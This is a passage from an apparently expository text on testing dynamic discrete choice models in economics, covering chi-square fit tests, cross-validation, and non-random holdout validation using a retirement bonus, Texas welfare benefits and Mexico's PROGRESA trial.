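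Andrews's version works with any estimator whose errors are approximately normal in large samples, and it lets the researcher choose the cells after looking at the data. It can also test one aspect of a model at a time. A companion paper, *Random Cell Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models* (Andrews 1985), notes that a rejection also gives information about the direction of the error.

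For a single age and a model estimated by maximum likelihood, both complications make the correct cutoff lower than the one for fixed probabilities, which is 9.49 with five options. An uncorrected statistic above 9.49 is therefore evidence against the model, provided the simulation was large. A statistic below 9.49 is inconclusive because it may still exceed the correct cutoff.

### When the same person appears every year

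Andrews developed his theory for nondynamic models, which matters for data that follow people over time. A table for one age contains each person once, so its observations are independent if the people are, but a table covering ten ages may contain each person ten times. Someone who is in school at 17 is more likely to be in school at 18, so a sample that by chance includes too many students at one age will probably include too many at the next.

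Adding up the yearly statistics as if they were independent can reject a correct model far too often. In the extreme case where nobody ever changes option, ten yearly tables with four options each are ten copies of one table. A researcher who treated them as independent would compare their total with 43.8, the 5 percent cutoff for 30 degrees of freedom. For a correct model with fixed probabilities, the total would exceed that cutoff about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

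The problem is less serious if each cell is a full recorded state, as in Rust's table of replacements by mileage. Repeated observations of one bus then cause no problem in large samples if conditional independence holds, though Rust's own tests cast doubt on that assumption for the newer buses. The career model violates the assumption by design because it includes unobserved types. Its recorded state also includes age, schooling, last year's choice and experience in three occupations, so using each full state as a cell would spread 12,359 observations over far too many cells.

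One remedy is to classify each person once, by their whole sequence of choices. Each person then falls into exactly one cell, so the tests for independent observations apply again. However, the number of possible sequences grows quickly, and five options over three years already give 125.

Another remedy is to find the cutoff by simulation. Kheifets and Velasco (2012), in *Model Adequacy Checks for Discrete Choice Dynamic Models*, prove that this works for tests they designed for single time series, such as a central bank's interest-rate decisions. Their models let past choices affect present ones but do not contain a forward-looking decision-maker. For people followed over several years, the same steps would be:

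1. Estimate the model and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate a new data set of the same size from the estimated model.
3. Re-estimate the model on the simulated data and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject the model if the original statistic exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones.

Step 3 accounts for the fact that the parameters are estimated, but it also makes the procedure computationally demanding. *Structural models for policy-making* describes repeated estimation of the career model as infeasible. A researcher could skip step 3 and compare each simulated data set with the original predictions. Under maximum likelihood, the resulting cutoff would be too high, so a rejection would still count against the model, but a pass would be less informative.

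### The same yearly shares from different histories

A corrected test can only detect errors that appear in the table. Suppose 1,000 people choose between working and staying home in each of two years, and each year half choose to work and half stay home. A model in which everyone decides by flipping a fair coin each year matches these shares exactly, so $X^2$ is zero in both years.

Now classify the same people by both choices at once. The coin-flipping model predicts 250 people in each of four cells. Suppose that in the data 450 work in both years, 450 stay home in both years, and only 50 switch in each direction. Every cell is off by 200, and

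$$X^2=4\times\frac{200^2}{250}=640$$

against a cutoff of 7.81. The model predicts that 500 people will switch when only 100 do. No table of yearly shares, however large the sample, could have revealed the error.

Kheifets and Velasco make the same point about their own tests, which convert each choice into a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to working, a person who stays home gets a random number between 0 and 0.7, and a person who works gets one between 0.7 and 1. When the model is right, these numbers are spread evenly and are independent over time. A test of the even spread alone has little power against a model that is wrong only about the dynamics, so they test pairs of consecutive numbers, which can detect both an uneven spread and dependence over time. In the example of the 1,000 people, the numbers are spread evenly in each year, but 90 percent of the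 pairs have both numbers in the same half of the range.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman 1981) shows how large the difference can be. Heckman studied married women who were aged 45 to 59 in 1968. He estimated several models on their employment from 1968 to 1970, then predicted how many women would follow each of the eight possible patterns of working and not working over the next three years. The models are probits without dynamic programming, but the comparison works the same way for any model that predicts sequences.

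One model left out both lasting unobserved differences between women and any effect of recent work on current work. It predicted that about 125 of the 198 women would change status at least once, which Heckman reports greatly overstated turnover. Its chi-square statistic was 221.8. An earlier model that allowed for lasting differences but left out the effect of past work predicted that only about 23 women would change status, and its chi-square statistic was 66.3.

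The model that included recent work experience but no unobserved differences between women fit worst, with a statistic of 4,419. The estimated effect of recent experience was about ten times as large as in a model that allowed for both, because it absorbed persistence that really came from differences between the women. The statistic was this large partly because it is sensitive to small cells, and the model predicted 0.02 women for one pattern and fewer than two for several others. The model predicted only about 51 changers, far fewer than the model with neither feature, so the two models' statistics exaggerate how much worse it fit. Heckman nevertheless concluded that using recent experience as a proxy for whatever makes some women work more than others was worse than using no proxy.

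### Tables that make the check stricter

A table of transitions from one year's option to the next is the obvious addition to a table by age. For the career model, it would have 25 cells, five for each of last year's options. It would directly test whether the re-enrollment cost and the other links between years produce the right amount of movement, but it would leave some explanations of persistence untested.

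In the example of 1,000 people, 900 make the same choice in both years. Each person may repeat last year's choice with probability 0.9 because that choice changed their situation. Or there may be two unobserved types of equal size, one that works with probability 0.947 each year and one that works with probability 0.053, with past choices having no effect. Both explanations predict that 450 people work in both years, 50 only in the first, 50 only in the second, and 450 in neither, but their predictions differ over three years.

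| Three-year history | Coin flips | Effect of last year's choice | Two types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same option throughout | 250 | 810 | 850 |
| One lasting switch | 500 | 180 | 100 |
| Switch and switch back | 250 | 10 | 50 |

If past choices have no effect, the order of a person's choices is uninformative, so a worwho stays home for one year is as likely to do so in the middle year as in the last. If choices change a person's situation, people who switch rarely switch back immediately. If the data came from a process in which last year's choice affects this year's, the two-type model would match the two-year table exactly but produce a statistic of about 98 on the three-year table.

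Economists also compare predicted and observed spell lengths, where a spell is an unbroken run of years in one option. Suppose 10 percent of new entrants to an occupation leave within a year. If everyone has the same constant chance of leaving, 35 percent will still be there after ten years. If half have a 2 percent chance each year and half an 18 percent chance, the first-year exit rate is still 10 percent, but 48 percent will remain after ten years, and their exit rate will have fallen to about 4 percent. A model can therefore match early exits but badly mispredict how many people stay for long periods. Flinn and Heckman (1982), in *Models for the Analysis of Labor Force Dynamics*, found that the discrete-time Markov model then common in labor economics, in which only the current status affects the chance of moving, was inconsistent with their data on young men.

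Some records in spell tables are incomplete. If a man enters white-collar work at 24 and leaves the data at 26, his spell lasted at least two years, but its full length is unknown. Applying the same cutoff date to the simulated careers makes the two tables comparable, but it does not recover the missing information. If the data end at age 26, they provide little evidence about whether the model is right about men of 50.

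Wages are a different check on a model because they help show why people made their choices. Two models might both predict that 34 percent of men do white-collar work at age 26, one because the jobs pay well and the other because men enjoy them. Comparing each model's predicted wages with the observed averages at that age, $32,756 in white-collar work and $20,739 in blue-collar work (in 1987 dollars), can help separate these explanations.

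The data contain a man's wage only in the occupation he chose. Aguirregabiria and Mira call such payoffs choice-censored. The simulated average wage in each occupation should therefore include only the simulated men who chose it. The men who chose white-collar work probably had better white-collar offers than the others, so their average wage exceeds the average offer. A model reproduces that average wage only if it correctly predicts both the offers and who accepts them.

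The career model is estimated on both wages and choices, so a good match to average wages is weaker evidence for the model than if only choices had been used. A stricter table would show, for both actual and simulated data, how closely a man's wage in one year predicts his wage in the next, among men with the same schooling and experience who stay in the same occupation. Because the model's yearly shocks are independent, its four types must account for nearly all the lasting wage differences within such a group. If actual wages are more persistent than simulated ones, either four types are too few or the shocks persist. Adding types or persistent shocks might improve the fit, but would involve the specification search that Todd and Wolpin warn about.

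## Predicting behavior under rules absent from the estimation data

Researchers also test models on holdout samples, because a specification search can improve within-sample fit without improving a model's predictions. A random holdout sample is enough to detect overfitting. Forecasting the effect of a new pension or a smaller welfare benefit is harder, and a sample of people who lived under rules different from the ones in the estimation data is a better test of a model's ability to do this.

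### Random holdouts and cross-validation

Economic theory does not determine how many unobserved types a model needs, and economists usually add types until the within-sample fit looks good. In the graduate lecture slides *Model Fit, Validation and Counterfactual Simulations*, Ransom describes how Lang and Palacios (2018) chose the number more carefully. They kept 20 percent of their sample out of estimation and compared the model's fit on the two parts. A likelihood ratio test would be awkward here because a type with no members can have any preferences, which makes the usual chi-square cutoffs invalid.

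The arithmetic of overfitting is simple for an ordinary parameter. The half-unit of log-likelihood that a useless one gains in the estimation sample comes from noise. In new data the noise is different, so the same parameter lowers the log-likelihood. With $n$ people in the estimation sample and $m$ in the holdout sample, the average loss is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

With an 80/20 split, that is one eighth of a unit, while chance moves the comparison by about half a unit either way. A single holdout sample of this size can therefore reveal a badly overfitted model but not one or two unnecessary parameters.

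Cross-validation uses the data more fully than a single holdout sample does. The researcher divides the sample into, say, five parts, estimates the model on four, tests its predictions on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each candidate dynamic model must therefore be estimated five times. If the data follow people over time, all of a person's observations should go in the same part. Otherwise, the researcher would be predicting some years of a person's life with a model fitted to other years of it.

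Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Cross Validation Based Model Selection via Generalized Method of Moments*, worked out the theory for structural models that researchers estimate by the method of moments instead of maximum likelihood. In this method, theory implies that certain averages should be zero, and the researcher picks the parameters that bring them closest to zero in the data. Komiyama and Shimao divide the data into $r$ parts and hold out $k$ of them at a time. If $S$ is the set of parts used for estimation and $\hat\theta_S$ the resulting estimate, a model's score is

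$$Q_{\text{valid}}=\frac{1}{\binom{r}{k}}\sum_{S}Q_{S,\text{valid}}(\hat\theta_S)$$

where $Q_{S,\text{valid}}$ measures how far the averages are from zero in the parts held out. The model with the lowest score wins. A common alternative is to penalize each model for its number of parameters, but that number can be a poor guide to the flexibility of a structural model. Two models with equally many parameters may differ in how finely they approximate the value function, for example.

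Komiyama and Shimao proved that if one of two models is correct and the other is wrong at every parameter value, the probability of choosing the correct one approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof does not cover a rival that contains the correct model as a special case, the textbook case of overfitting. For rivals with more parameters than the correct model, they relied on simulations, in which cross-validation usually selected the correct model and comparing within-sample fit often did not. They also compared dynamic and static models of demand using sales data from a British online retailer, and the model that performed better varied by product.

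Their theorem assumes that the process generating the data stays the same over time, and a new policy violates that assumption. For example, a model of retirement could consist only of the share of workers who leave at each age. With a large sample, it would predict a random holdout sample very well, but it would also predict that offering workers a year's pay to retire has no effect.

### Holding out people who faced different rules

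In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation* (working paper 2005, journal version 2007), Keane and Wolpin argued for choosing a holdout sample whose members faced a very different policy from those in the estimation sample. A forecast is less likely to succeed by luck when the policies differ more.

They trace the idea to McFadden (1977), who forecast ridership on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, before it opened. He estimated a random utility model, a static relative of dynamic discrete choice models, from data on how people already traveled, and later compared its forecast with actual ridership. Nobody in his estimation sample had the option of taking BART.

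Other things may change while a new railway is being built, and the people McFadden observed after the opening were not those he had observed before it. If such a forecast fails, the model may be wrong, or something besides the policy may have changed. A randomized trial largely removes this problem, but such trials are rare, and so are abrupt policy changes. Keane and Wolpin therefore proposed that researchers create tests from ordinary data by leaving out of the estimation, for instance, a state with unusual welfare rules or a city with unusual prices or taxes.

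Researchers can also estimate a model on data from after a rule change and predict behavior before it. Keane and Moffitt (1998) did this with a model of work and welfare, using data from after a 1981 law changed the American welfare rules. The same people can supply both the estimation data and the data to be predicted, if researchers rely on what people say they would do. Ransom cites Delavande and Zafar (2019), who asked students about their preferences over schooling with its actual costs and in a hypothetical world without those costs. They estimated their model on one set of answers and predicted the other.

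Researchers can also hold out a different kind of data. Eckstein and Wolpin (1990) estimated a model of job search from the length of unemployment spells alone, then checked its predictions about the wages people accepted. Everyone in that test faced the same conditions, so it gives evidence on whether the model explains the spells correctly, but only indirect evidence on how people would respond to new conditions.

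### A retirement bonus

In 1982 a large American company offered many of its older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, used the offer to compare several models. They estimated each model on departures in 1980 among 993 men in nonmanagerial jobs who were at least 50 at the start of that year. They then predicted, for each age, what share of the 800 men still there in 1982 would leave.

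Even without the bonus, the company's pension gave these men strong reasons to leave at particular ages. For a man of 50 with 20 years of service, staying until 55 instead of 54 would raise the present value of his retirement benefits from about $33,000 to $56,000. At 60, with 30 years of service, he could draw a full pension and gained little by staying longer. The models, estimated from responses to these incentives, had to predict how men would respond to a bonus they had never been offered.

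The simplest models were probits, in which the probability of leaving depends on a weighted sum of variables such as age, earnings, accumulated benefits and the amount another year of work would add to those benefits. In the other two kinds of model, a worker looks ahead to every possible retirement age. Income $Y$ from work is worth $Y^{\gamma}$, and a pension $B$ is worth $(kB)^{\gamma}$. If $k$ is above 1, a dollar is worth more to someone who does not have to work for it.

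In the option value model, which Stock and Wise had developed earlier, the worker calculates the expected value $E_tV_t(r)$ of retiring at each future age $r$. He stays if the best of these exceeds the value of retiring now:

$$\max_{r>t}E_tV_t(r)>E_tV_t(t)$$

In the dynamic programming model, a worker stays in his job if another year's work plus the discounted value of choosing again next year is worth more than retiring now. The model therefore uses the expected value of a maximum, which is never smaller than the maximum of expected values used in the option value model.

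Rust illustrated the gap in a comment on a follow-up study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1994), in *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement*. Suppose a man earns $W$ a year, has two years left, and values a year of retirement at $1.2W$. Retiring now is worth $2.4W$ and retiring after one more year is worth $2.2W$, so he retires under both the option value and dynamic programming rules. If next year's wage is instead either zero or $2W$ with equal probability, the average is still $W$, and the option value worker still retires. The dynamic programming worker sees that he can work next year if the wage is high and retire if it is not, which is worth $1.6W$ on average. Working this year is then worth $2.6W$, so he doesn't retire yet. Rust thought the two models made similar predictions mainly because Lumsdaine and colleagues assumed that workers knew their future wages.

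The table below gives results for the more informative versions. Both chi-square statistics compare the predicted and actual numbers of departures at each age.

| Model | Log-likelihood, 1980 | Chi-square, 1980 | Chi-square, 1982 bonus | Estimated β |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probit: gain from staying | −299.22 | 59.1 | 180.3 | – |
| Probit: gain from staying, and age | −277.75 | 35.5 | 108.2 | – |
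| Probit: earnings, pension and Social Security | −281.38 | 28.2 | 67.5 | – |
| Probit: earnings and pension | −284.85 | 38.2 | 57.3 | – |
| Option value | −280.32 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 0.895 |
| Dynamic, extreme value shocks | −279.57 | 38.2 | 33.5 | 0.620 |
| Dynamic, extreme value shocks, varying tastes | −277.25 | 36.2 | 33.4 | 0.583 |
| Dynamic, normal shocks | −276.49 | 40.7 | 25.0 | 0.916 |
| Dynamic, normal shocks, varying tastes | −276.17 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 0.920 |

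The probit with the best sample chi-square, 28.2, had a chi-square of 67.5 under the bonus. Every option value and dynamic programming model that Lumsdaine and colleagues estimated, including the simpler versions left out of the table, had one between 24 and 44. Someone choosing by the 1980 chi-square would have picked the wrong kind of model. The log-likelihood would have been a somewhat better guide because the normal dynamic models have the best values, but the probit with age comes within two units of them and predicts behavior under the bonus far worse.

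In that probit, age accounts for most of the pattern of departures in 1980, leaving little for the financial gain from staying to explain. A bonus changes the financial gain but not age, so the model wrongly predicts almost no response. The probits that use pension and Social Security benefits greatly overpredict departures, which Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute to those models' assumption that workers look only one year ahead.

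### What the bonus does and does not settle

A few ages can make a chi-square statistic large. The option value model predicted that about 7 of the 20 men still at the company at age 65 would leave in 1980, but 17 did. This age alone contributes almost 15 of the model's total chi-square of 53.5. Ages 52 and 53 contribute another 22, because eight men left and the model predicted fewer than two. Among men aged 54 to 64, who matter most for the bonus, the model did much better than its total suggests.

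None of the forward-looking models predicted the peak in departures at age 65. Lumsdaine and colleagues called it an "age-65 retirement effect" unrelated to earnings or benefits. Rust attributed it to health insurance. Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public insurance program, at 65, and a worker in poor health may stay in a job until then to keep the company's coverage. In their follow-up study, Lumsdaine and colleagues added the average cost of Medicare to the value of retiring, but this did not improve the predictions at 65. Rust replied that workers who fear ruinous medical bills value insurance at much more than its average cost, and that a model he built with Phelan, in which these bills are uncertain, reproduces the peak.

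The predicted and actual departure rates under the bonus also show why it is hard to say which model predicts best. The rates are percentages of the men still employed at each age. The dynamic model is the one with extreme value shocks and no variation in tastes.

| Age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 | Option value | Dynamic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
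| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

Both models predict a large rise in departures, and both overpredict how many men in their mid-fifties will take the money. Lumsdaine and colleagues judged that the option value model predicted the response slightly better than this dynamic model, but the dynamic model has the lower chi-square statistic, 33.5 against 37.5. The two rankings differ because the option value model is closer to the actual rates at every age from 57 to 62, while the dynamic model is closer from 63 to 65, where the option value model's errors are very large. Which one predicted better depends on whether an employer cares more about men of 60 or men of 64. The normal dynamic models have the lowest statistics, but even 24 is more than chance alone would usually produce. With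 exactly the right probabilities, the statistic would average less than one point per age, or under 17 in total. Sampling error in the 1980 estimates accounts for some of the excess.

The estimates of β are harder to accept than the ranking. β is about 0.62 with extreme value shocks and about 0.92 with normal shocks, although the log-likelihoods differ by only three units. A man would value $1,000 ten years away at about $8 today under the lower estimate and more than $400 under the higher one. Rust found it "a bit disturbing" that such different parameters could imply such similar behavior.

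The bonus was a poor test of this difference because it was paid at once, so men who discount the future heavily and men who do not would both value it at close to its face amount. They would value later benefits differently, so a model that has passed a test on one policy may still be unreliable for another. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated the abolition of early Social Security benefits, which would raise the earliest claiming age from 62 to 65. The dynamic model with extreme value shocks predicts that the share of 62-year-olds who leave would fall from 26.9 to 17.7 percent, while the version with normal shocks predicts a smaller fall, from 24.1 to 20.5 percent.

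Predictions can depend even more on which existing rules the model includes than on the choice of shocks. When Lumsdaine and colleagues re-estimated the normal model as if the company had no pension, the predicted share leaving at 62 fell from 29.1 to 8.1 percent after the same Social Security reform. A model that omits the pension attributes to Social Security some of the departures that the pension caused.

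Two commentators raised doubts about the bonus as a test. Sylvester Schieber, of a benefits consulting firm, pointed out that an employer needs to know which workers will leave as well as how many, and that the comparison by age covers only how many. A model could predict the right number of departures at 60 and be wrong about nearly every individual. He added that some of the men had probably moved to other jobs, although the study counts every departure as a retirement.

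James Smith, an economist at RAND, worried about the timing of such bonuses. Companies offer them when they want to shrink, and workers who expect layoffs or poor raises have other reasons to leave. He knew of one company whose survival was in doubt when it made its offer, and whose managers had allegedly threatened to fire workers who refused. If bad news added to the departures in 1982, a model that overstated the effect of the bonus would look more accurate than one that estimated it correctly.

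Smith preferred to test the models by applying one company's estimates to another, which does not depend on a bonus. The follow-up study has results from both kinds of test. At a second company, Lumsdaine and colleagues estimated the models on 1982 departures and predicted the response to an offer in early 1983. That offer combined a separation payment with higher pensions for many workers over 55. Departure rates rose to between three and five times their 1982 level.

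For men and women together, the option value model fitted the 1982 data better, with a chi-square of 30.9 against 59.2 for the dynamic model. Under the offer, the dynamic model fitted better, with 68.7 against 86.5. The estimates of β were again far apart, at 0.96 and 0.56. For Smith's test, a likelihood ratio test did not reject the hypothesis that men at the two companies had the same preferences in the dynamic model, but it did reject the hypothesis in the option value model. The result for the dynamic model is encouraging because the companies had different pension plans, but it covers only two large employers and a single year at each.

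### Predicting Texas from five other states

In their own application, Keane and Wolpin studied young American women and Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program. States set their own benefit levels. Between 1967 and 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings could receive on average $654 a month in Michigan, counting food stamps, but $377 in Texas (both in 1987 dollars adjusted to New York prices). Keane and Wolpin estimated their models on women in California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio and used Texas as the holdout sample because it had the lowest benefits.

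Keane and Wolpin's dynamic model is much larger than the retirement models. Every six months from age 14, a woman decides whether to attend school, work part time or full time, marry, become pregnant and claim welfare, which gives her up to 36 combinations. Job and marriage offers arrive by chance. Women belong to six unobserved types that differ in tastes and skills. Each woman forecasts her state's future welfare benefits from its past ones. Keane and Wolpin fixed the discount factor at 0.93 a period.

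For comparison, they estimated four multinomial logits, which relate a woman's choices directly to her circumstances without explicitly modeling planning. The main logit has 240 parameters, about as many as the dynamic model, and includes the current benefit for a mother of one and a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each state. The second replaces the fixed effects with each state's average benefit over the whole period. The other two use five numbers instead of one to describe the benefit rules; one has fixed effects and the other has state averages.

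The next table shows the actual and predicted percentages for women aged 26 to 29. The logit is the main specification, which includes state fixed effects.

| | Five states: actual | Logit | Dynamic | Texas: actual | Logit | Dynamic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On welfare, white | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| On welfare, Black | 21.6 | 21.6 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| On welfare, Hispanic | 15.2 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
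| Working, white | 71.1 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Working, Black | 61.1 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
| Working, Hispanic | 56.1 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 63.9 |

In the five states, neither model is clearly better. In Texas, the logit is usually closer. The dynamic model's worst error there was to predict that 17.7 percent of Black women in this age group received welfare, when 7.3 percent did.

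Keane and Wolpin summarized the fit at all ages with the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares. The root mean squared error for welfare receipt, in percentage points, is as follows.

| Model | Five states: white | Black | Hispanic | Texas: white | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit, one benefit, fixed effects | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
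| Logit, one benefit, state average | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Logit, five benefit measures, fixed effects | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Logit, five benefit measures, state averages | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Dynamic | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

The logit with five state averages fits the five states as well as the competing models do, but it predicts that most women in Texas are on welfare. Five averages are enough to reproduce any pattern of differences among five states, so the estimation sample hardly restricts what the model predicts for a sixth. The within-sample results showed no sign of this problem, and a significance test strongly favored using all five benefit measures. A random holdout sample from the same five states would probably not have revealed it either.

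The logits with fixed effects had low errors, but they used information about average behavior in Texas. A model estimated on five states has no constant for Texas, so Keane and Wolpin, as they explain in a footnote, estimated that constant from the Texas data and held the other parameters fixed. The logit with one benefit and its state average used no Texas choices, so it offers a fairer comparison with the dynamic model. Here the results are much closer, with the logit slightly ahead: the dynamic model has the lower error in 5 of 12 comparisons, which cover four outcomes (welfare, work, pregnancy and school) for three groups of women.

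### Giving the other states Texas's benefits

A policymaker would want to know what would happen if the other five states cut their benefits to the Texas level. Keane and Wolpin used the models that had predicted Texas acceptably to predict this. The table shows the predicted percentages for women aged 26 to 29 before and after the cut.

| | Logit, fixed effects | Logit, state average | Dynamic |
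|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On welfare, white | 4.5 → 17.1 | 4.5 → 0.7 | 7.1 → 5.8 |
| On welfare, Black | 21.6 → 53.0 | 22.1 → 7.1 | 27.9 → 24.3 |
| On welfare, Hispanic | 10.2 → 34.5 | 9.1 → 0.9 | 15.7 → 11.6 |
| Working, white | 78.7 → 48.7 | 77.9 → 90.1 | 69.7 → 71.1 |
| Working, Black | 62.1 → 27.2 | 61.6 → 80.7 | 57.6 → 61.6 |
| Working, Hispanic | 66.8 → 31.9 | 67.2 → 86.7 | 55.3 → 58.9 |

Of the two logits shown, the one with fixed effects had the lower error in Texas. It predicts that making welfare less generous would more than double the number of women who claim it and raise the average number of children Hispanic women have before age 28 from 1.5 to 5.1.

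The two logits give different results because they estimate the effect of benefits from different comparisons. Fixed effects absorb every lasting difference between states, so the estimated effect comes only from changes within a state over time. Keane and Wolpin suggest that states may have cut benefits when recessions or demographic change raised welfare enrollment, which would make low benefits appear to cause high enrollment. Women may also respond differently to a cut they expect to be temporary, although Keane and Wolpin doubt that this alone could explain such large increases. Without fixed effects, the estimate relies mainly on permanent differences between states, so it also reflects anything else that distinguishes high-benefit states from low-benefit ones.

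A model can predict the level of welfare use in Texas correctly and still be badly wrong about the effect of benefits. In the logit with fixed effects, the constant for Texas can offset a benefit effect of the wrong sign. For Black women aged 26 to 29, the dynamic model predicts welfare use of 27.9 percent in the five states and 17.7 percent in Texas, a gap of 10.2 points. Giving the five states Texas's benefits lowers their predicted use by only 3.6 points, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the women in Texas and those in the five states. In the logit with state averages, by contrast, lowering benefits to the Texas level is enough to reduce predicted use to 7.1 percent, almost exactly the actual Texas figure. The two models therefore imply very different reasons for the low welfare use in Texas, and data on how many women there claimed welfare cannot show which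 is right.

### Data or prior judgment?

Keane and Wolpin rejected the logits because their forecasts conflicted with three "strong priors" about what a benefit cut would do. Welfare use should fall, and work should rise by no more than welfare use falls. Schooling should not fall, because skills matter more to women who expect to support themselves by working. The logit with fixed effects violates the first prior. The logit with state averages correctly predicts that welfare use falls and work rises, but for white women aged 26 to 29 it predicts that work rises by 12.2 points while welfare use falls by only 3.8. It also predicts a drop in schooling.

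Nobody had observed the five states under Texas's benefits, so this last step rests on economic judgment. Keane and Wolpin acknowledge that they would have chosen the logit with fixed effects on the holdout errors alone. Their judgment is easiest to defend for the direction of the effect. It would take strong evidence to show that lower welfare benefits make many more people choose welfare, and the changes in benefits don't provide it because they may have been responses to rising enrollment.

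The limit on work is more open to question. A woman who is not on welfare might work more today because welfare would be a poorer fallback later, so employment could rise by more than welfare use falls. Keane and Wolpin report that their dynamic model stays within the limit in every group, but their tables show small exceptions. Among Black women aged 26 to 29, work rises by 4.0 points and welfare use falls by 3.6, and for white women of that age the figures are 1.4 and 1.3. The excess is tiny compared with the logit's, but it means that the limit is only approximate. Even so, a 12-point rise is implausible, though perhaps not impossible.

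The dynamic model's success is also partly circular. Keane and Wolpin write that its economic assumptions ensure that work will not rise by more than welfare use falls and that schooling will increase. If so, the model had little chance of failing on those points, and its success on them is little evidence that the size of its predicted response is right. They regard this as an advantage of such models, since theory keeps the forecasts within reasonable bounds where data are lacking. That is a good reason to prefer the dynamic model to a logit that predicts nonsense, but a weaker reason to believe that the cut would reduce welfare use among Black women in their late twenties by 3.6 points rather than 10.

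To choose among these forecasts on evidence, economists would need to observe how welfare use and work changed when a state altered its benefits for reasons unrelated to its caseload. Keane and Wolpin proposed the reforms of the mid-1990s as the next test, because states introduced work requirements and time limits in different forms. They warned that other economic and social conditions may have changed too.

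## Predicting one arm of a randomized trial from the other

Keane and Wolpin could not tell from their data how much of the low welfare use in Texas was due to its low benefits. In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who receives a benefit (the treatment arm) and who does not (the control arm), so the difference in behavior between the two arms estimates the effect of the benefit without any economic model.

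Researchers can use that estimate to test a model they estimated on only one arm. If the model mispredicts the other arm's outcomes, differences between the two populations are not a plausible explanation. The model may be wrong, or the miss may be due to sampling error, which affects both the estimated parameters and the outcomes in the other arm. Researchers also have to rule out that the trial changed behavior in the control arm, as it might if people there expected to receive the benefit later.

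### Child wages in place of a subsidy

A model estimated on the control arm has to predict the response to a benefit that nobody in that arm received. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, faced this problem with a Mexican program that paid parents to keep their children in school. Public schools charged no tuition, so the data contained no price differences to extrapolate from. But attending school still cost children the wages they could have earned.

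Their simplest example is a family with one child that considers only the current year. The child can earn a wage $w$ or go to school, which the parents value at $\alpha+\varepsilon$ pesos. Here $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed taste shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. The child goes to school if $\alpha+\varepsilon$ is at least $w$, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{school})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-w}{\sigma}\right)$$

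where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the government pays a subsidy $b$ for attendance, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{school})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-(w-b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

The subsidy has the same effect as lowering the child wage by $b$. Suppose 70 percent of children attend school where the child wage is 3,000 pesos a year and 80 percent attend where it is 2,000. The model then predicts that a subsidy of 1,000 pesos would raise attendance by 10 percentage points among children who could earn 3,000.

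The argument requires wages to differ between families. If every child could earn the same amount, the data would identify only the ratio $(\alpha-w)/\sigma$, and many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ would fit equally well but imply different responses to a subsidy.

A subsidy also makes the family richer, which matters if richer parents choose more schooling. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, show how to allow for this by rearranging the family's budget. With parental income $y$, and with $s$ equal to 1 if the child attends school and 0 otherwise, consumption is

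$$y+w(1-s)+bs=(y+b)+(w-b)(1-s)$$

A subsidized family therefore has the same options as an unsubsidized family with $b$ more income and a child who could earn $b$ less. If incomes and wages vary enough, the control arm contains such families.

The rearrangement assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. The estimates also depend on wage differences that are unrelated to how much parents value schooling. Todd and Wolpin assume that living nearer to a city raises a child's wage without changing the parents' preferences. That is open to doubt, since families near cities may see more use for an education.

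Wage data were also scarce. Only about 8 percent of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, and those who did had probably received better offers than the rest. Todd and Wolpin estimated that the average offer was about a third of the average wage among children who worked, so their forecast depends heavily on how they modeled the decision to accept a job. They compared actual and predicted wages for only 163 working children, and the predictions were about 10 percent too high for boys and 28 percent too high for girls.

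### Mexico's school subsidy

The Mexican government launched the program, called PROGRESA, in 1997. For the trial, it randomly assigned 320 rural villages to treatment and 186 to control. From the fall of 1998, poor families in the treatment villages received monthly payments for each child who attended at least 85 percent of school days. The payments rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 for a girl and 225 for a boy in ninth grade. Together with smaller payments for health and nutrition, they raised the average family's income by about a quarter.

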